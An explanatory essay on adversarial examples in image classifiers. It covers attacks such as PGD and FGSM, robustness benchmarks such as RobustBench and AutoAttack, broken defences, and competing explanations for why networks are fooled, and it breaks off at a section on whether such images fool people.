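# Training AI systems to resist deceptive inputs: why they can be fooled, what robustness costs in ordinary accuracy, and whether scale helps

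## What a deceptive input is and how resistance to it is measured

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "bird" or "truck". Good classifiers label nearly every ordinary photograph correctly, but almost any of them can be made to return a wrong label by changing the photograph so slightly that people hardly notice. The usual way to train a classifier to withstand such changes is adversarial training, which changes the training images anew at each training step to fool the classifier, while keeping their original labels. The resulting classifier is harder to deceive, but it usually gets more ordinary photographs wrong.

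That leaves a developer choosing between ordinary errors, on inputs nobody tampered with, and exploited errors, which an attacker causes on purpose. On the late-2020 leaderboard of RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, a standard model, trained only on ordinary images, labelled 94.78% of the unaltered test images correctly and 0.00% of them after a strong attack. A robust model that Madry and colleagues published in 2018, trained adversarially, scored 87.14% and 44.04%. Which model is better depends a good deal on who will be sending it images. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that any loss of ordinary accuracy may be too much where an attack is very improbable and an error under attack does little harm.

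### Loss, gradient and attack

A neural network uses many adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn the pixel values of a picture into one score per label, and it then turns the scores into probabilities. The loss measures how bad the result is. In image classification, it is commonly the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right label, so a probability of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss rises as each weight rises. Training repeatedly computes the gradient and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

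The same calculation serves the attacker. As the essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* explains, one can take the slopes with respect to the pixels instead of the weights. They show which pixels to darken and which to brighten, by tiny amounts, to make the loss go up. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the most common attack, repeats this many times:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x\, \ell(f(x_t), y))\big)$$

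Here $x_t$ is the picture after $t$ steps, $y$ its right label, $f$ the classifier, $\ell$ the loss and $\alpha$ the size of a step. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, and $\Pi$ pulls the picture back whenever it has strayed further from the original than the attacker's allowance permits. (Despite the name, the attacker is climbing.)

### Budgets, norms and threat models

That allowance is the perturbation budget, written ε. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the usual formal definition. An adversarial input, or adversarial example, for a picture $x$ with label $y$ is a point $x + \delta$ with $\|\delta\| \le \epsilon$ and $f(x+\delta) \ne y$. The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of the change $\delta$. Researchers mostly use the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value, and the ℓ2 norm, which is the square root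 of the sum of the squared changes.

The choice of norm matters because a model that resists attacks limited in one norm may still be fooled by attacks limited in another. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, each running from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to about 3% of the brightness range. If every value changes by that much, the ℓ2 size of the change is about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 that is common for such pictures. An attacker with the ℓ2 budget cannot make that change, but can shift a single value by half the full range, about sixteen times what the ℓ∞ budget permits.

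The norm and budget are part of the threat model, the stated assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and may change. Some attackers are satisfied with any wrong label, while others need a particular one. A malware writer, for example, wants a malicious program to be classified as harmless. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can compute gradients directly, while a black-box attacker has no access to the weights and at most sees the model's outputs. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming a white-box attacker, much as cryptographers assume that the enemy knows the cipher. A model that resists an attacker who knows everything also resists one who knows less, but the reverse does not hold. Keeping the weights secret would also give little protection. In *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016)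 fooled image networks by changing one pixel or a small set of pixels while observing only the networks' outputs.

With a threat model in hand, one can write down the two quantities to compare. Ordinary training aims at a low expected loss, the average over pictures and labels as they normally come:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big]$$

Robust training aims at a low expected worst-case loss within the budget:

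$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \ell(f(x+\delta), y)\Big]$$

The second quantity is also an average over pictures, but it is taken after the attacker has made the most damaging change to each one. It can never be lower than the first quantity, because the attacker can leave a picture unchanged. It can be much higher, because the attacker needs only one bad point near each picture.

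The worst case is worth knowing even when nobody expects an attacker. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion times. A million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but someone searching for it may well find it.

### What the scores mean

Most measurements in this field use three collections of labelled pictures. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplanes, frogs and trucks. CIFAR-100 has the same number of pictures at the same size, but in 100 classes. The most common version of ImageNet has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, at much higher resolution.

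Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that a model labels correctly. The accuracy gap is a robust model's clean accuracy minus that of a comparable standard model. For the two models above it is −7.6 percentage points, though the networks differ somewhat in depth. Robust accuracy is ideally the share of pictures that a model labels correctly under every possible attack within the budget. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench*, the paper behind the leaderboard, that computing this exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which in practice rules it out for large ones. So researchers run an attack and count the pictures that the model still labels correctly. The result is an upper bound, since a better attack might cause more errors. Methods that prove a model's resistance give lower bounds, which are often far too low.

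Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed AutoAttack to bring the upper bound close to the true robust accuracy. It combines four attacks that need no manual tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and differ in the loss they maximize. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that flips the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, only queries the model and uses no gradients. Each attack runs only on the pictures that the earlier ones failed to break. Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10%.

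RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack at fixed budgets of 8/255 (ℓ∞) or 0.5 (ℓ2) for CIFAR images and 4/255 (ℓ∞) for ImageNet. A robust accuracy is meaningless without the budget and the attack used, because every model fails if the attacker can turn any image into any other, and every model looks safe if the attack is weak enough. Results differ even between strong attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) listed the adversarial training of Madry and colleagues at 47% on CIFAR-10, while AutoAttack later gave 44.04% at practically the same budget.

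Some researchers think the standard test is too harsh. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack at 8/255 alters images so much that simple detectors catch nearly all of them, and that it becomes weaker as image resolution rises. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses milder attacks for its main comparison because AutoAttack reduces nearly all models without robust training to below 10% accuracy. These are fair reasons not to treat a leaderboard score as the probability that a real attack will succeed. The objection about detectors is weaker than it looks, though, because AutoAttack doesn't try to evade them by default. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), Carlini and Wagner tried to evade ten proposed detectors and succeeded against all of them.

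### Discovery, and a run of broken defences

Research on deceptive inputs predates the current interest in images. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) traces it to work from 2004 onwards on spam filters, which a spammer could get past with a few well-chosen changes to an email. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) introduced gradient-based attacks in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013. They attacked programs that detect malicious PDF files by counting keywords in the file's structure. Removing keywords tends to corrupt the file, but adding them is easy, and 5 to 10 additions got malicious files past a linear detector almost every time. An attacker who lacked the detector and trained a substitute on just 100 files did only slightly worse.

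Also in 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found the same weakness in deep networks for images and coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest ℓ2 change that would produce a label of their choosing, and found one for every picture they tried. Changes averaging under 1% of the brightness range made AlexNet, a well-known ImageNet classifier of the time, label a series of pictures "ostrich".

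Random noise does far less harm than changes tailored to fool a classifier. Szegedy and colleagues added noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and the classifier still got about half of them right. When they used tailored changes about one-sixteenth as large, it got none right. Tailored changes also carried over between models. Digits altered to fool one small network caused errors 20.3% of the time in another network of a different size. Random noise about one and a half times as large as those alterations caused no errors in the second network, and noise more than four times as large caused errors only 5% of the time.

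Researchers then proposed many defences, but most failed against adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat a particular defence. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on the same flaw. Their attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, reducing four to 0% accuracy. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen more defences, whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks on them.

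Athalye and colleagues found that the defence hid the gradient but left the adversarial inputs in place. PGD follows the gradient, so when the gradient is missing or misleading, PGD stalls and the tester records the attack as resisted. Biggio and colleagues had already encountered this problem in 2013. Their neural-network detectors seemed much safer than the linear ones because the output was nearly flat over wide regions, so the attack could not get started. The attack worked once they added a term to it that made malicious files more closely resemble legitimate ones.

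Croce and Hein give perhaps the simplest example of overestimated robustness. The slope of the usual loss shrinks towards zero as the probability a network assigns to the right label approaches 1. Multiplying all of the network's scores by a large constant changes none of its decisions, but it pushes that probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds the slope to exactly zero. In one published CIFAR-10 defence, almost every slope was zero and PGD failed. Dividing the scores by a constant restored the slopes and exposed the overestimate. Since this rescaling also left every decision unchanged, the original network had been just as easy to fool.

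Other defences hide the gradient in more elaborate ways, and Athalye and colleagues found a way around each:

- Some clean up the picture first, with a step that has no usable slope. The attacker runs that step normally but computes the slopes as if it did nothing, which is nearly true, since the cleaned picture resembles the original.
- Some alter the picture at random on every run. The attacker averages the slopes over many runs.
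- Some pass the picture through a long loop of computation in which the slopes vanish or explode. The attacker rewrites the input in a form that the loop leaves unchanged, and so avoids having to differentiate through it.

They also listed five warning signs of a hidden gradient: a one-step attack beats a many-step one, a black-box attack beats a white-box one, an unlimited budget does not bring complete success, random search finds adversarial inputs that PGD missed, or a bigger budget does not help the attacker. Researchers then began to treat passing this checklist as proof of real robustness. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn against this in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, because some hidden gradients show none of the expected signs. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they examined,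 and they conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. Croce and Hein therefore offer AutoAttack as a minimum test, and RobustBench excludes models with zero gradients, random components or an optimisation loop, since no standard attack measures their robustness reliably.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still counts adversarial training among the few defences that hold up under adaptive attack, but says that no defence yet combines provable guarantees with practical robustness at scale.

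### Attacks outside the budget

It is convenient to assume that an attacker can change each pixel only slightly, but real attackers have other options. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees changes a large share of its pixel values, many by far more than a budget of 8/255 allows, though any person sees the same scene. A patch attack leaves most of the picture alone and puts something conspicuous, such as a printed sticker, in one part of it. An attacker who alters a physical object, such as a road sign, does not set the pixels directly, so the alteration has to work at whatever angle and in whatever light the camera records it. In text, a word cannot be changed by 3% the way a pixel's brightness can, and a swapped word may be plainly visible and still leave the meaning intact. Altered malware only has to keep doing its harm, as Carlini and colleagues observe, so it need not resemble the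 original program.

Carlini and colleagues call the threat model in which an attacker can make only small changes to an input highly limited. They defend it because it is precise enough for a claim of robustness to be proved wrong, and because a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom. But a model that resists small changes may still fail against other attacks. Croce and colleagues describe robustness to small changes as necessary but not sufficient, and Athalye and colleagues note that training only on ℓ∞ attacks gives limited protection against changes measured by other norms.

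## Why vision models are fooled by changes people ignore

The earliest guess was that deep networks are too complicated. If a network's output changes sharply between its training pictures, there could be tiny pockets of wrong labels close to every picture. An ordinary test picture would almost never land in a pocket, but an attacker could search for one. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) notes that this guess doesn't explain why training would produce such pockets. Later explanations attribute the errors to many small effects adding up, faint patterns that really do predict the label, the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, or the crowding of many features into too few neurons. These explanations overlap, and more than one can be true.

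### Many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the trouble is nearly the opposite: networks behave too simply. Their argument starts from a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. When an attacker adds a change $\eta$ to a picture $x$, the score becomes

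$$w \cdot (x + \eta) = w \cdot x + w \cdot \eta$$

An attacker who wants to raise the score and may change each value by at most ε does best by adding ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracting ε wherever it is negative. Every change then raises the score, and the total increase is $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of values. If the average size of the weights stays the same, the attacker can shift the score further in a picture with more pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

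A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet classifiers, has 150,528 values. Suppose the average weight size is 0.01 and an attacker changes each value by 1/255, the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The score then shifts by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. In a two-class classifier that turns scores into probabilities with the logistic function, that is enough to lower the probability of "bird" from 95% to 5%.

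If the attacker chose the signs at random, most of the contributions would cancel. Assuming the weights are all of similar size, the typical shift would be 0.01/255 × √150,528, or about 0.015. That is 388 times smaller than the tailored shift, and it would move the 95% by less than a tenth of a percentage point. This is why tailored changes did so much more harm than random noise in the experiments of Szegedy and colleagues.

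Deep networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that they come close over short distances, because designers build them from nearly linear parts that are easy to train. If so, a single step should be enough to fool them. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels once and moves every value by the full budget in the harmful direction:

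$$\eta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x\, \ell(f(x), y))$$

PGD takes many smaller steps of the same kind. A single step is already the strongest possible attack on a linear classifier, and on a deep network it approximates the strongest attack with little computation.

The approximation worked well. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the error rate of a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99% when the attack could change each pixel by a quarter of the brightness range. People still read such digits easily, since each pixel is essentially ink or no ink. A deep maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, a similar network misclassified 87.15% of images after a change of 0.1 in rescaled pixel units. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved a digit steadily along the attack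 direction, the class scores rose and fell in nearly straight lines, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range instead of appearing and disappearing, as they would have if the errors lay in fine pockets.

They also tested a network built from radial basis function (RBF) units, each of which responds only to inputs near a stored pattern. The one-step attack still made it misclassify 55.4% of digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. Errors made with such low confidence are much less dangerous than confident ones.

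The linear account leaves some things unexplained. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that some adversarial inputs work where the classifier is far from linear, and that less linear classifiers have not turned out to be more robust. The account also explains how an attacker exploits the weights, but not why training produced weights that correspond so little to what people see. Tanay and Griffin blamed overfitting in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016). They argued that the boundary between two classes can extend beyond the region where the data lie and run very close to it. The weights would then be an accident of the particular training pictures, but experiments by Ilyas and colleagues suggest otherwise.

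### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

One explanation is that a network's weights respond to faint patterns in photographs that people overlook but that do correlate with the label. A network trained only for accuracy will use these patterns as readily as it uses ears or wheels. An attacker can reverse the patterns with changes too small for anyone to notice.

Ilyas and colleagues make this precise for two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one. It is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does so after an attacker has made the worst allowed change $\delta$ to each picture:

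$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\, f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature agrees with the label on average in unaltered images, but under attack its average agreement falls below zero. The linear account fits within this one. A faint pattern spread over thousands of pixels can reliably predict the label because many small contributions add up, and an attacker can reverse that signal with many small changes that add up in the opposite direction.

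To test the idea, the researchers tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. Nobody can delete a feature from a picture directly, so they used a robust model as a filter. The model's second-to-last layer produces a list of numbers, which alone determine its predicted label. For each training picture, they picked another at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps until the robust model produced nearly the same numbers for it as for the original. They gave the rebuilt picture the original's label. Because the starting picture was random, any other patterns left over from it were unrelated to that label. They then trained a new network on the rebuilt pictures in the standard way, without attacks, and tested it on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures. The robust columns below give accuracy under PGD attacks at two ℓ2 limits on the size of the change.

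| How the network was trained | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard training, pictures rebuilt with a robust model | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard training, pictures rebuilt with a standard model | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

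A network given standard training on the filtered pictures withstood the weaker attack on nearly half of the test set, although it had never seen an attacked picture. Rebuilding the pictures with a standard model did not help, so the gain came from the features the robust model uses and not from the rebuilding. The gain also held under longer attacks, with up to 2,500 PGD steps lowering accuracy by no more than two points. The network was still much less robust than an adversarially trained one, partly because the rebuilt pictures differ from real ones. On unseen pictures rebuilt in the same way, its robust accuracy against the weaker attack was 62.49%.

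In the companion experiment, only the non-robust features were useful for predicting the label. For example, Ilyas and colleagues altered a picture of a frog, within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, until a standard model classified it as a horse, then labelled it "horse" in a new training set. To a person, it still looks like a frog with the wrong label. The researchers altered and relabelled every training picture this way, trained a new network on the results in the standard way, and tested it on ordinary pictures with their correct labels. If the alterations had only reflected meaningless quirks of the original model, the new network should have learned nothing useful about real horses.

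In one version, each new label was random. The new network then labelled 63.3% of the ordinary test pictures correctly, where guessing would give 10%. In another version, each class was given the next class's label, so all frogs were labelled "horse" and all horses "ship", and the new network scored 43.7%. On Restricted ImageNet, which sorts animal photographs into nine broad groups, the two versions scored 87.9% and 64.4%, respectively.

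The lower scores, which came from shifted labels, are the stronger evidence. When labels are random, the alteration may push visible shapes slightly towards the new label, and the network could learn from that. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that this effect can supply a small part of the accuracy. Under shifted labels, visible shapes point to the wrong answer. A network that had learned from them would call every frog a horse and score near zero, but only 16.2% of this network's answers followed the shifted labels. When Ilyas and colleagues repeated the experiment with alterations computed on a robust model, the new network did learn the shapes, giving the shifted label 65.5% of the time and the correct one 5.8% of the time.

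### Some adversarial inputs are only bugs

The online journal *Distill* published several replies in August 2019, collected in Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues' *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). The most damaging was Nakkiran's *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), which describes adversarial inputs that carry no useful features. PGD changes a picture in whatever way raises the target label's probability, and part of that change may be real evidence for the label. Getting a network to label a dog as a plane, for instance, might involve making the picture a little bluer, since planes usually appear against the sky. Nakkiran removed that evidence by searching for changes that made one network return the chosen wrong label while ten other networks, trained the same way from different starting weights, still returned the right one.

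At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, these changes fooled the targeted network 98.6% of the time, almost as often as PGD. Nakkiran then repeated the shifted-label experiment with these changes. A network trained on ordinary PGD changes classified 23.7% of real pictures correctly. The network trained on the new changes learned nothing from them about the classes they imitated. It classified only 2.5% of real pictures correctly and gave 75.9% of them the shifted label.

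Nakkiran also gave an example in which overfitting causes adversarial inputs even though the data contain no fragile patterns to exploit. Every picture is all black or all white, apart from slight noise in the pixels, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule separates the two classes and withstands very large changes to the pictures. Nakkiran trained a deep network on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted almost every label, including the wrong ones. It then changed its answer on nearly every test picture when an attacker moved each pixel by 0.01. To fit a white picture labelled "black", the network has to answer differently for that picture than for the nearly identical white pictures around it, so its answer has to change over a very short distance. When training stopped after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

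In a response printed with Nakkiran's comment, Ilyas and colleagues said they had never meant to blame features alone. They claimed that useful non-robust features exist and cause at least part of the problem, so fixing bugs will not eliminate it. That seems right, because standard PGD found changes that taught a new network real classes without any special construction, while Nakkiran needed one to avoid them. The distinction does little to help a defender, though, since an attacker can use either kind of change.

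Another reply, *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, suggested that the new network is just recovering the old one. Each altered picture carries the label that the old model gives it, and training on enough of these pictures might be enough to copy that model. Ilyas and colleagues answered that the effect also appears when the new network has a different architecture, so it can't be copying weights. It could be copying the old model's features, but that was their original explanation. Nakkiran's results also weigh against the idea that the old model's labels are enough, because those pictures carried such labels too, and the new network learned almost nothing about real pictures from them.

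The definition of a non-robust feature is the weaker part of the account. Nakkiran called it vacuous because, by that definition, every dataset has non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues concede, citing Goh's *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), that combining a useful robust feature with a useless fragile one can produce a non-robust feature. They reply that such features would not have taught a network to recognise ordinary pictures, so the experiments support a stronger claim than the definition expresses. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reopened the dispute by comparing robust and non-robust features across different training methods.

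### Errors are never far away in high dimensions

A third account, which requires neither fragile patterns nor overfitting, is that a small rate of ordinary errors is enough by itself to make a model easy to fool. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested this idea in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, first circulated as *Adversarial Spheres*. They invented a task simple enough to analyse exactly. Each input is a random point on one of two hollow spheres that share a centre in 500-dimensional space, one with radius 1 and the other with radius 1.3. The task is to tell which sphere the point is on, which can be done by measuring its distance from the centre.

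A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million new ones. Gilmer and colleagues then ran a version of the PGD attack that moves a point along its own sphere, so the altered point is still an ordinary input with the same correct label. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

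They proved that something like this has to happen. Let $p$ be a classifier's accuracy on the inner sphere, at least one half but less than 1, and let $n$ be the number of dimensions. The average distance $d$ from a random point to the nearest error then satisfies

$$d \le O\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a bell curve has a share $p$ of its area to the left. For an accuracy of 99% it is about 2.33, so in 500 dimensions the average distance is at most roughly 0.10.

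The proof uses the fact that, of all error regions covering a given share of a sphere's surface, the one that is farthest from other points on average is a cap, the piece that a flat cut slices off around a pole. In three dimensions, a cap with 1% of the surface is a small disc, far from most of the sphere. In 500 dimensions, nearly all of the surface lies close to the equator, whichever pole one picks. A cap covering even 1% must therefore extend almost to the equator, which puts it close to nearly every point.

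The bound holds for any classifier, regardless of training. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with 29 million weights. For all of them, the measured distances were close to the maximum the theorem allows, so on this task the networks were about as robust as their error rates permitted.

A simpler network shows how errors can be rare even when they lie close to correctly classified points. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere with 500 axes, and it classifies every point correctly only if each axis has a length between 1 and 1.3. After training on a million points, it made no errors on 20 million random ones, although well over half of the axes had the wrong length. These mistakes average out for a random point because its length is spread over all 500 axes, but an attacker can cause an error by choosing a point that lies mostly along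 the worst axes.

The theorem covers only points spread evenly over a sphere. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) extends the argument to images with pixel values between 0 and 1, provided each class takes up enough of the space. Whether photographs meet that condition is hard to check, since nobody can write down the distribution they come from. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018), Khoury and Hadfield-Menell instead assume that the data lie on a low-dimensional surface inside a much larger space. A decision boundary can then separate the classes well on the surface but misclassify points just off it, and an attacker can move an image off the surface in many directions.

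The best evidence against applying the sphere argument to real pictures comes from Gilmer and colleagues, who proposed it. They constructed a hypothetical error region for MNIST that contained 1% of the digits and lay at an average ℓ2 distance of 6.59 from the rest. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. The geometry of the digits would therefore allow errors to be about five times further away, so something else must explain why they are so near. Digits differ from one another mostly along a few directions, whereas points on a sphere vary equally in all directions.

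The theorem applies only to classifiers that make some errors, so it does not show that robustness is impossible. The ellipsoid network made no errors when it was trained on an unlimited supply of points. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that makes almost no errors on natural or adversarial points from the spheres, even with a modest amount of data.

### Many features sharing the same neurons

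Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause inside the network. In research on the inner workings of networks, a feature usually means a direction in the space of neuron activations that represents something, such as fur or a wheel. A layer with $n$ neurons can have only $n$ directions at right angles to one another. But most features are absent from most pictures, so a network can store many more than $n$ features by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition.

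When one feature is active, every feature that overlaps with it seems slightly active too. Training can suppress this interference by setting a threshold, which works as long as few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many. If a thousand features each overlap with the target feature by 0.05, raising each of them by 0.1 adds 0.005 a thousand times, and the target's activation rises by 5. Small changes add up as they do in the linear account, but across features inside the network instead of pixels, and the attacker can repeat this at every layer.

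Gorton and Lewis tested this on toy networks that squeeze 100 features into 20 neurons and then try to recover them, a set-up from Elhage and colleagues (2022). The rarer the features are in the data, the more of them such a network stores. Across 30 toy networks with different degrees of feature rarity, those with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to attack. The one sharp exception was a case where the features had formed opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In the two networks that Gorton and Lewis compared in detail, the average overlap between features was about twice as large in the standard network as in the robust one. In the toy networks, then, superposition and robustness each affected the other. Some robust networks were more robust than their amount of superposition would suggest, which Gorton and Lewis attributed to differences in how the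 features overlap.

In real networks, they could test only whether robustness affects superposition, not the reverse, because nobody has a way to control superposition there. Nobody can measure it directly either, so they used sparse autoencoders, small auxiliary networks that rebuild a layer's activity from a few features at a time and do worse when superposition is high. They trained these on versions of ResNet18, an ImageNet classifier, that other researchers had trained against ℓ2 attacks of different sizes. The autoencoders rebuilt the activity of the more robust networks better.

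The toy results are good evidence that superposition can cause the weakness. The ResNet18 result is harder to interpret. Gorton and Lewis know of no reason other than reduced superposition why rebuilding would get easier, but this would also follow from the account of Ilyas and colleagues. A robust model that has dropped its non-robust features has fewer features to store, and so less superposition, whether superposition or those features made the standard model vulnerable. The two accounts may well be compatible, since Gorton and Lewis attribute the mislabelled frogs to an attack activating overlapping combinations of features that are useful in their own right.

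### Why one attack often fools many models

Adversarial inputs made for one network often fool others trained separately, and the networks often even agree on the wrong label. This counts against explanations that blame the errors on quirks of individual networks. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* makes the point with a comparison to software, where different hastily written programs are unlikely to share the same bug.

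Goodfellow and colleagues explained why changes that fool one network often fool others by saying that networks trained on the same task all come to resemble the same linear classifier. A change would then transfer if it were large enough and pointed roughly along the shared weights. They tested this by showing a linear classifier and an RBF network digits that had fooled a deep maxout network. When the linear classifier also got a digit wrong, it gave the same wrong label as the deep network 84.6% of the time. For the RBF network, the figure was 54.3%. These results support the idea that shared linear behavior explains a large part of the errors that transfer, though Goodfellow and colleagues accept that it doesn't explain all of them.

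The feature account gives a reason for the resemblance. Non-robust features belong to the data, so networks trained on similar data are likely to learn similar ones. Ilyas and colleagues also used the account to predict that architectures learning more from altered, relabelled pictures would be easier to fool with attacks made on the model used to alter the pictures. They trained five architectures on pictures altered to fool a ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet18. Those that scored higher on the ordinary test set were easier to fool with attacks made on the ResNet-50.

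Nakkiran's adversarial inputs fit the same pattern, since a new network learned nothing from the alterations and they also hardly transferred. At a budget of 8/255, they produced the intended wrong label in a newly trained network 0.8% of the time, against 52.1% for PGD. With a larger ℓ2 budget of 2.5, the figures were 1.7% and 82.5%. Some loss of transfer was to be expected because Nakkiran had designed the alterations not to fool ten other networks, but the newly trained network was not among the ten. Ilyas and colleagues added these alterations to their plot of learnability against transfer and found that they fell on the trend line.

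The sphere theorem does not explain transfer. It guarantees that every imperfect classifier has errors near most points, but two classifiers could have those errors in quite different places. Gorton and Lewis say that superposition can explain transfer, among other things. This would require separately trained networks to overlap their features in similar ways. There is a hint of this in their toy networks, where standard and robust versions trained on equally rare features arranged them in strikingly similar patterns. Of the proposed explanations for transfer, the one based on non-robust features has the most direct experimental support.

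### What each explanation implies about a cure

If near-linearity is the cause, less linear networks should resist attack better. Goodfellow and colleagues tried to build deeper relatives of the RBF network, but every version nonlinear enough to resist attack did badly even on its training pictures. They hoped that better training methods would eventually remove this conflict. Their account also explains why some simple remedies fail. Adding random noise to the training digits left the maxout network's error rate under attack at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the noise, compared with 89.4% without it, because random changes mostly cancel out. Combining twelve networks still left an error rate of 91.1% when the attack targeted all twelve, as one would expect if they share most of their weaknesses. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a deep network can in principle represent a function that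 resists small changes, but that the training procedure has to be changed to make it learn one.

The feature account leads to the same conclusion, but it also implies that more data of the same kind, or a closer fit to it, would only help a standard model learn fragile patterns better. A developer has to keep the model from using those patterns, either by filtering the data or by training against an attacker, and should expect to lose some of the accuracy they provided. Where the cause is overfitting to wrong labels, as with Nakkiran's black and white pictures, a simpler remedy is to clean the labels or stop training earlier.

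Gorton and Lewis propose that adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy because, on the superposition account, a robust network has to store fewer features in the same number of neurons. If so, adding neurons might let a robust model keep its features separate without losing many of them, but their experiments did not test this.

The sphere argument implies a different remedy, which is to make fewer ordinary errors. On the spheres, this is the only way to become much more robust. There are other ways for real pictures, since adversarial training has made MNIST classifiers more robust without lowering their ordinary error rate. Even where the theorem holds, improving accuracy adds robustness slowly. In 500 dimensions, cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million raises the upper limit on the average distance to an error only from about 0.10 to about 0.21.

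## Whether the same images also fool people

A picture of a frog altered to fool a model counts as an adversarial input because people can still see that it shows a frog. Researchers long assumed that such changes have no effect on human vision. This is hard to test because nobody can compute the gradient of a person's answer with respect to the pixels. Experimenters instead alter pictures to fool neural networks and check whether the same pictures also change people's answers. Because the changes are designed to fool a particular network, it is fairer to compare people with a second network that the attacker did not use. Even if tailored changes can slightly shift people's answers, people may still be harder to fool than models.

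### Pictures shown for a fraction of a second

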